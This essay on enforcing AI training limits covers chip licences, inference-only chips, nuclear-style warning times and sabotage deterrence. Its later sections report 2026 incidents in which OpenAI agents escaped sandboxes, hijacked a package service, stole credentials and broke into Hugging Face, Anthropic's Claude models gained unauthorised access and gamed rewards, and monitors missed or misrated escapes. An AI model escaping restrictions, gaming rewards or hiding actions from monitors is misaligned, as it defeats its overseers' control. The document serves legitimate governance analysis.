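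Tampering is harder to assess. A violator needs an attack that works on thousands of chips, and 1,000 off-switches on each chip would make physical attacks laborious. The firmware version is probably weaker, since Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to hack current chips' security features.

Theft of the regulator's secret key would do more damage than an attack on any one chip, because the thief could sign unlimited licences. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so the regulator couldn't replace it on chips already in use. Requiring signatures from several regulators would force a thief to steal several keys.

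Requiring several signatures would also keep any single official from switching off a company's or a country's chips. If a chip needs both American and Chinese signatures, though, either government can shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign, but if one signature is enough, each government can license its own violations. Spare licences would give a country some time to object to a refusal, but they would also let a violator keep training for just as long.

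A 2025 proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a secure processor beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the chip's work against rules that the parties to an agreement could update. It could therefore enforce a limit on training directly, whereas a firmware licence only counts cycles until the next renewal. The proposal would also need more new hardware than a firmware licence.

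These schemes are still designs, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws in California and New York require them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Location checks would help a regulator notice smuggling, but they wouldn't prevent anyone from using the chips to train a model.

### Chips that can only run approved models

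In early October 2026, the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty other researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run approved models for the public. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. Another co-author, Krueger (2026), points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that a thief or smuggler couldn't use such chips to advance AI either. Once inference-only chips had replaced the old stock, nobody would have to renew a licence or react to a training run in time.

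Running a model takes only a forward pass through its layers, while training also needs a backward pass and a way to write new weights. According to Holliday, an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Such restrictions may be hard to build into a programmable chip, because both passes consist mostly of matrix multiplication. An owner could probably find a way to train on any chip that multiplies arbitrary matrices quickly.

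A safer method is to etch the weights of one approved model permanently into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1, made by the Toronto start-up Taalas. The HC1 contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. Taalas says it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published an independent test. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 of these chips.

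Even the HC1 has some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves. Somebody could train an adapter on a few ordinary chips and load it onto thousands of HC1s. The HC1s might also help with an RL run by generating attempts with the latest adapter while a small hidden cluster calculated the updates. A treaty could require approval of adapters too, but the chip would then need a way to check that an adapter had been approved.

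Permanent weights also have a commercial drawback, because a chip loses much of its value when a better model comes out. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a pause would make such chips more attractive because the approved models would stay current for longer. A safety flaw in an approved model would also last longer, unless an adapter could fix it.

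### Finding and retiring the old chips

Stopping new production is probably the easier half of the plan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits onto chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the English version of Eichengreen and colleagues' article in Mint. The machines' mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that a halt to production is feasible and that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is impossible today because it would be too large and complex. *The Closing Window* (2026) also describes new chips as considerably easier to track than those already sold, but mentions the speculative risk of a manufacturing method that doesn't need such huge factories.

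The old chips would remain in use until inference-only chips could replace them. In the meantime, governments would have to register the old chips and verify that nobody was training on them. Fithian admits that the tools for this are still being developed. The plan could also leave some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their work and do it in the open.

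Fithian is optimistic mainly because a violation would have to be very large to matter. He guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would do about 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, and newer chips would do more. Eichengreen and colleagues say that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The violator would have to pretend throughout that the chips were doing other work. Fithian adds that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI.

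His figure for Astra is a guess, but it suggests that frontier runs haven't become shorter since Grok 3's 90 days. If violators also needed four to six months, an authority that responds within 30 days could stop them.

Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That would leave at most about 20,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If these were all H100s and one violator had them, it would need about four years at 40% utilisation to do 10^27 FLOP. That would be slow enough for a pause meant only to prevent models well beyond Astra. But the same chips could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, so locating 99.9% of chips wouldn't be enough to enforce every treaty.

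The 99.9% figure is also much higher than anyone has achieved so far, given how many chips have no known owner. Fithian expects governments to do better because AI chips leave long paper trails and companies that hide them from the tax authorities lose large deductions. This is convincing for ordinary businesses, but smugglers already give up those deductions. If 1% of the chips, about 200,000 H100s, stayed hidden and one group held them all, they could do 10^27 FLOP in less than five months.

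### How long the pause could last

Eichengreen and colleagues say that a pause could continue for a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At the usual 3x a year, a decade looks far too long. Suppose a model clearly better than Astra takes 10^27 FLOP when the pause begins. A violator with 20,000 hidden H100s would need the following time to train a model of the same ability later:

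| Years into the pause | Efficiency improves 3x a year | Efficiency improves 1.2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 161 days | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 54 days | 2.3 years |
| 10 | less than an hour | 234 days |

After ten years at the faster rate, 16 H100s could do it in a month. A decade is plausible only if the pause also slows research a great deal. It probably would, because researchers test new training methods by training models, and they would have far fewer chips. Hidden chips would also break down, and their owner would struggle to replace them. But researchers could still make progress in the scientific preserves, on small clusters and with help from approved models, so nobody can say how much research would slow.

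The plan does address the risk from growing compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause that both sides obey, a country that starts cheating can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. Under a hardwired pause, the stock of chips that can train would shrink. This would also weaken a common objection about what happens after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) recounts a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an agreement could cause very fast progress once the agreement ends. With inference-only chips, developers would first have to rebuild much of their training capacity, though they could still use any better algorithms at once.

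Eichengreen and colleagues list other weaknesses. American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and the companies whose models win approval could become privileged monopolists. The pause also wouldn't remove the risks from existing models. Krueger cites a growing cybersecurity crisis as a reason to act, but inference-only chips would let approved models keep running. A model that can already help hackers would be stopped only if it failed the approval process.

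Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great and that companies can make it safe. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate an international deal.

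Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of the plan, although he expects further cyberattacks could change what politicians consider reasonable. Krueger wants the Congress that convenes in 2027 to take up a pause, and says a moratorium on new data centres, which many voters supported in the November midterms, wouldn't be enough.

The ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing. If one openly refused, other countries could withhold machines and parts. Fithian thinks this would slow the refusing country a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

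## Enforcement between states: nuclear warning times and the threat of sabotage

If a government rejects a pause, or only pretends to accept one, its rivals must work out how much warning they would get of a forbidden run and what they could do in the time left. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the problem of warning times for decades. Some writers on AI think rivals could rely on the threat of sabotage to enforce the limits.

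### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectorate is roughly the size Shavit's scheme would need, plans its inspections around the time a state would take to make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb.

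The agency aims to detect missing material within about the conversion time. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency may accept a longer delay in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The table also gives the number of H100s that would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in the same time at 40% utilisation.

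| Starting material | Conversion time | H100s for a run of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 290,000–410,000 |
| Pure compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | 140,000–410,000 |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 32,000–96,000 |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months | 7,900–32,000 |

The IAEA calculates these times on the cautious assumption that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process and has built the other parts of the bomb. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that the violator has already installed its chips, prepared its data and debugged its code, and to count the time from the first training update.

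The agency also plans for states that cheat at different speeds. It makes periodic checks during the year to catch a state that removes a significant quantity at once, and it does a full accounting of the material to catch one that removes a little at a time. Shavit's monthly sampling resembles the full accounting, so a treaty that relied on it would also need more frequent checks on large clusters.

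The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had an explicit target for warning time, measured as "breakout time", or how long Iran would need to get enough material for one weapon if it broke its commitments. The Obama White House said the deal would extend this from two or three months to at least a year for the first decade. Iran had to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98%, and for ten years it couldn't use its advanced centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* asks how fast Iran could produce the material, whether anyone would detect it before Iran finished, and whether anyone could stop it. A limit on training compute likewise has to leave other states enough time to detect a violation and the means to stop it.

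A treaty could set a breakout time for AI too. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a year's warning would require that no violator have more than about 7,900 H100s outside monitored sites. A violator with 32,000 to 48,000 would need two to three months, as Iran did before the deal. Chips are like centrifuges here, and checkpoints and published models are like the enriched stockpile, since they represent work already done. A state can't give up published weights the way Iran could give up 98% of its uranium, because nobody can recall them.

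### Where the comparison fails

The time limits for detection that suit nuclear material would be too long for AI. A state that has just finished converting nuclear material for a weapon still has to assemble the bomb, and it has material for only one. Other governments can negotiate, impose sanctions or attack in the meantime. A developer that has just finished training has a working model the same day and can run copies of it on every chip it owns. An AI authority therefore has to detect the training run well before it ends.

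IAEA safeguards on nuclear material also end once it has been used up, or diluted so much that nobody can practicably recover it. Inspectors could never be sure, however, that every copy of a model checkpoint was gone.

A breakout time for AI would shrink even if everybody kept to the agreement, because algorithms would keep improving. At the usual 3x a year, a one-year breakout time would fall to 41 days after two years. The Iran deal's restrictions on centrifuge research addressed a similar problem, though centrifuges improve much more slowly. Iran's breakout time was down to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association (2021), but that was after the United States had left the deal in 2018 and Iran had begun exceeding its limits.

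An AI inspectorate would share some of the IAEA's difficulties. In the 1990s, the IAEA had to expand its work beyond declared facilities after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in states that had accepted full safeguards. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with the many chips that have no known owner.

### Sabotage as a substitute for inspectors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes how states might restrain each other without a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, which would deter both from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction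 (MAIM). The sabotage would begin with covert interference in training and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. The MIRI draft treaty also allows force as a last resort, but MAIM depends on the threat of force from the start.

The idea has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes. It describes mutual sabotage as a possible default outcome for AI, but says that stability would require each side to see the other's projects clearly and be able to damage them. The nuclear programmes all lasted years, so a saboteur could fail several times and try again.

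MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a country that attacks can expect a devastating reply. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, objects that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, which is a nuclear attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that critics shouldn't hold MAIM to the standards of retaliation, because it works by disrupting a project in advance. That is a fair answer, but it makes timing much more important, because sabotage must take effect before training ends, while a state can still retaliate for a nuclear attack after the missiles land.

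Suppose the 30-day response time consists of 14 days to detect the run, 7 to identify the sites and the government responsible, 8 for leaders to decide, and 1 to attack. The attack would come a day after a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s had finished. The saboteur has to know whose run it is and where to find it, even though Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. They mean that the victim needn't know who sabotaged it.

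### Finding the project and recognising the red line

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres may be poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for spies to notice, or in one of many scattered laboratories. False alarms are just as dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack it.

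Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that automation increases gradually, so a rival could never identify the day a developer crossed the line. METR's finding that AI already accounts for much of Anthropic's faster progress makes this objection stronger than it was in 2025. MIRI also thinks such a line comes too late, because a state could go very quickly from lawful automated programming to a decisive advantage. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks.

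Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the length of a recursion at months to years. This reply also applies to short training runs, because a recursion would involve many of them. A rival could miss several six-day runs and still have months to interrupt the programme. But the reply doesn't help an authority that wants to prevent one particular model from being trained, which is the purpose of a compute threshold.

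Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Ambiguity can make a rival cautious, but if the rival goes ahead anyway, leaders who never settled what would justify an attack have to argue about it while the run continues. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest continual talks to clarify the line, and drawing it earlier if a recursion turns out to be too fast. Both would reduce the eight days allowed for a decision in the example above.

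### What sabotage would achieve in time

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and resume from the last good checkpoint. If they noticed after five days, they would lose about five days of training.

Damaging the chips harms the developer more, but it delays a run substantially only if the attack disables most of them. MIRI says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack disabled 11% of 100,000 H100s before a run began, the run would take 33 days instead of 29. To stretch the run to a year, the attacker would have to disable about 92% of the chips.

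Replacing the hardware would take much longer than restoring a checkpoint. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A missile strike could therefore delay training for much longer than covert interference could, although a developer with copies of its checkpoints elsewhere could resume training on any surviving cluster.

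Even that threat might not deter a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM for the research institute RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their objection that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state may as well try, and a short run gives it a better chance of finishing before the rival acts. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even when it fails to deter, because protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows the project down. A state that hardens its data centres and refuses to talk also reveals its intentions, which would help others justify stronger action.

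### Short runs and escalation

Gradual escalation takes time because a saboteur that starts with covert interference has to wait to see whether it worked, warn its rival and give the rival a chance to back down. A six-month run leaves enough time for this. If the run takes 29 days and detection takes half of that, the saboteur might have time for only one attempt and would be tempted to start with the attack most likely to succeed.

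*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a similar concern about better security. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone. Arnold describes how fear could make this worse, since each side might expect to be attacked as soon as it seemed close to superintelligence and decide to attack earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard these as dangers of racing to superintelligence in general, and say that MAIM's warnings and inspections would reduce them. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had written a strategy for it. But their remedies mostly depend on rivals agreeing to let each other inspect their data centres. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would have to win the right to inspect by threatening to punish activity it can't yet see, and that threat wouldn't be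 credible. Ordinary espionage gives states some visibility to begin with, so the problem isn't completely circular, but espionage is unlikely to detect a six-day run.

Some of the RAND authors have proposed ways to reduce the need to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, suggest deterring conflict through resilience, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurance. A country confident that it could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack before a training run ended.

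### Data centres as early warning

The best reply to the problem of short runs is that a large run needs a large data centre, which takes much longer to build than the model takes to train. MIRI recommends drawing the red line earlier, when chips are concentrated in data centres or when they are manufactured. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how long each way of getting chips takes, along with the length of a 10^27 FLOP run on an H100 cluster of plausible size.

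| Source of chips | Lead time | Example cluster | Run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | about none | 1,000 | 79 years |
| Buying | about half a year | 30,000 | 2.6 years |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | 300,000 | 96 days |
| Building a very large site and its power plant | 2–3 years | 1 million | 29 days |

A violator that starts without a cluster can't gain much by building a bigger one. Going from 300,000 chips to a million shortens the run by 67 days but adds about a year of construction. A rival that watches the building site has time to protest, negotiate and threaten before training starts, and an attack on an unfinished building wouldn't destroy a model and would probably kill fewer people than an attack on a working one.

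Construction can be much faster than the one to two years that Epoch AI considers typical. xAI built its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Adding the 90 days that Grok 3 took to train gives about seven months from the start of construction to a finished model. If somebody recognises the site early, they would still have about seven times the 30-day response time.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably detect a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Images can show the size of the buildings and their cooling equipment, which analysts can use to estimate roughly how many chips the site could hold. Electricity demand can also reveal a very large site. Epoch AI estimates that a million chips need more than a gigawatt, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. At the same power per chip, a cluster of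 10,000 needs only about 10 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out among ordinary industrial users.

States have to give the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it, so inspectors don't have to wait for satellites to detect it. A similar rule for data centres would give more warning than any other report considered so far, and the amount of warning wouldn't depend on when the developer chose to start training.

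The warning from construction is of little use once the cluster exists. Companies build large data centres to serve customers and train permitted models, so rivals can't treat each one as a violation. The owner of 100,000 H100s could move its customers elsewhere and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP 29 days later. The run would need only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. Rivals would have seen the construction years earlier and correctly concluded that it was lawful. The IAEA leaves construction out of its conversion times and assumes that the state already has its facilities, presumably for the same reason.

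A switch to training may not be visible from outside, because the buildings stay the same and a busy cluster uses a lot of electricity whether it is training a model or answering customers. Probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's could tell the two apart, but only with access to the chips.

Construction therefore gives useful warning mainly of runs too large for any existing cluster, and that warning becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If they improve by 3x a year, a model that needs a million chips when construction begins needs only about 111,000 for a run of the same length two years later. The violator could then cancel the new data centre and use one it already has.

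Moving the red line back to chip production would limit this problem, but MIRI acknowledges that it would also delay the benefits of lawful AI. A rival needs inspectors or spies inside clusters that are already in use. Arnold warns that the spying could cause a crisis, because information that shows how close a project is to superintelligence may also help the spy's country build it.

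## Training halted by OpenAI and Anthropic between July and September 2026

A company can see inside its own clusters without inspectors or spies, so it should be able to stop training faster than any government could. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, and their published accounts give an idea of how fast a developer can halt training when it wants to. They acted because AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had broken into other organisations' computers or got around restrictions. Neither company was enforcing a limit on compute, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

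### How long OpenAI took to notice the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they were looking for the answers. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some help from a version of the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol that had fewer safeguards.

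The agents weren't supposed to have internet access. They got it through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, which they had also turned into a message board for sharing methods and stolen credentials. OpenAI had several chances to notice this before the attack:

- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
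- On 27 June, a day after agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed Artifactory, staff discovered the takeover, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

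The alert that finally led to a halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, while agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. They did not link the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, when the two companies compared the credentials each had found.

According to Dubach, Hugging Face had cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, six days before that alert. It didn't know whose agents they were, so it could defend itself but couldn't stop the runs behind the attack. A government that saw only the outside effects of a forbidden run would have the same problem.

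Training continued after the test was stopped. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked its weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had been in light use. OpenAI needed nine days after identifying the model responsible to find a checkpoint still running on its own computers. An outside authority taking custody of every checkpoint would probably need longer, even if the developer cooperated.

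The late detection also affected what the model learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. It later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If staff had stopped that run in May, the model might never have learned some of the habits it used in July.

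### The pauses of July and August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did so partly to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and partly because of early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules.

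OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. The company restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while continuing to hold back some smaller experimental runs. (In August it had called the large run "planned", so it isn't clear whether any training had taken place before the hold.)

OpenAI didn't publish the exact dates of the two-week pause. Its announcement came 29 days after it identified its agents, about as long as a 10^26 FLOP training run takes on 100,000 H100s. An outsider relying on such announcements could have missed an entire run in that time.

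No government order or binding promise required the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay Astra's release. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

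Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period. This is sensible for a developer trying to fix a particular weakness, but it is harder to enforce than a fixed period, because an outsider can check whether a set time has passed but not whether a company has taken enough time. Axios also points out that nothing ensures companies will take enough time.

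### Half an hour for the alert and half an hour for the decision

In August, OpenAI also described a rule with a time limit for each step. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and send possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

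OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

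The second half hour is the more important change, because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure, much like a chip licence that lapses unless the owner can account for how the chip has been used. On 27 June, the staff on call had correctly worked out that agents were misusing Artifactory, so they couldn't have called the alert a false alarm. If the alert had counted as critical, the new rule would have required them to pause the test two weeks before the attack.

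Better detection would also have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face and at least nine days before the alert that led to the halt. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what the agents had done.

The first 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring system detects something, so no deadline applies to behaviour it misses. The system also relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Other researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to a model's goals. Fortune reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

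The monitoring requirement covers all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has also covered any other use of Astra with tools. It doesn't cover pretraining, in which the model has no tools to misuse. The system also doesn't check whether runs are too large, so a developer could exceed a compute limit without setting off an alert.

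OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, although this varies a lot by type of work. In an RL run, that inference is mostly the model generating attempts. If generating attempts took all of the run's compute and the monitoring ran on the same chips, the run would take 20% longer, so an 8-day run would take nearly 10 days. The real increase would be smaller, since updating the weights also takes time.

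If a similar rule applied to a compute limit, an hour would be fast enough. A developer using 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can complete about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in an hour, or 0.14% of a 10^26 FLOP run. An hour would be fast enough even for the MIRI draft's much lower limit.

### The run that didn't stop automatically

On 20 September, an agent in an RL run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found it could reach the live internet through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it used this route to ask a public chatbot a test question about the capital of France. When the chatbot answered correctly, the agent sent 18 more questions.

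OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began investigating three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI beat its target time for the alert but missed the one for the pause by about two hours.

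OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, but its monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than they were. Mediafax reports that reviewers sometimes assumed an agent hadn't reached an outside service because it had failed to get the information it was looking for.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. For the tests, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI then fixed.

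OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days earlier was 20 September, the day of the incident, but OpenAI had said it decided on the wider pause later, so the wider pause was probably somewhat shorter.

OpenAI permanently abandoned only the run in which the agent had escaped. Business Standard quotes the company as saying that it wouldn't resume training that model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI planned to start a new run with additional safeguards, and other runs could continue from their last checkpoints.

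### A safety case before each large RL run

In September, OpenAI also proposed that a safety case should precede further frontier RL runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Like an advance notice, it comes before the first update, so it suits both short and long runs.

The run that went wrong on 20 September already had a safety case, based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In fact, the model could reach the internet. Monitoring detected this in that instance, but it didn't work reliably in the other cases OpenAI found.

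The safety case didn't prevent the escape, but it made stopping the run easier to justify. Once one of its assumptions had failed, OpenAI no longer had its original grounds for continuing the run, and it didn't have to show that the agent had done damage. A regulator could enforce a compute limit the same way if the safety case had to state the run's planned total FLOP.

This would work only if someone other than the developer could reject the safety case or check its assumptions. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to management, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Outside reviewers have had a more limited role. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents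 could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Anthropic's paused environments

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic looked for similar problems. On 30 July, it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks on unreleased models.

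An RL environment is a task together with the software in which the model attempts it. A single run can use many environments, so Anthropic could withdraw the risky ones and keep training on the others. This is cheaper and more precise than stopping a run, but it would be very hard to verify from outside, because the chips could stay just as busy throughout the pause and even a probe that recognises training would show no change.

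The pause gave Anthropic time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models work, according to a statement in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For its evaluations, the company built a classifier that recognises escape attempts, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. It then adapted the classifier for reinforcement learning so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it. Because the classifier blocks an action before a person is consulted, it removes the delay that OpenAI had on 20 September.

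By the end of August, most of Anthropic's RL training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review, and others for a new version of the classifier. Anthropic gave no dates for when the pause began or when each environment returned, so its response can't be timed as OpenAI's can.

In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards during a reinforcement learning run. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour. If Anthropic had caught the problem in May instead, as OpenAI might have done with its research model, it would have had to discard months of work or leave the behaviour in place.

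Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training too long. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a warning.

### What an outside enforcer would still have to do

The table divides OpenAI's response times into the time taken to detect a problem, decide what to do and halt the activity. For the attack on Hugging Face, detection time starts at the first theft of data from its systems. OpenAI's timeline doesn't fully separate deciding from halting.

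| Episode | Detect | Decide | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over Artifactory, 26 June | 1 day | staff decide against stopping the test | service offline 9 days after the takeover |
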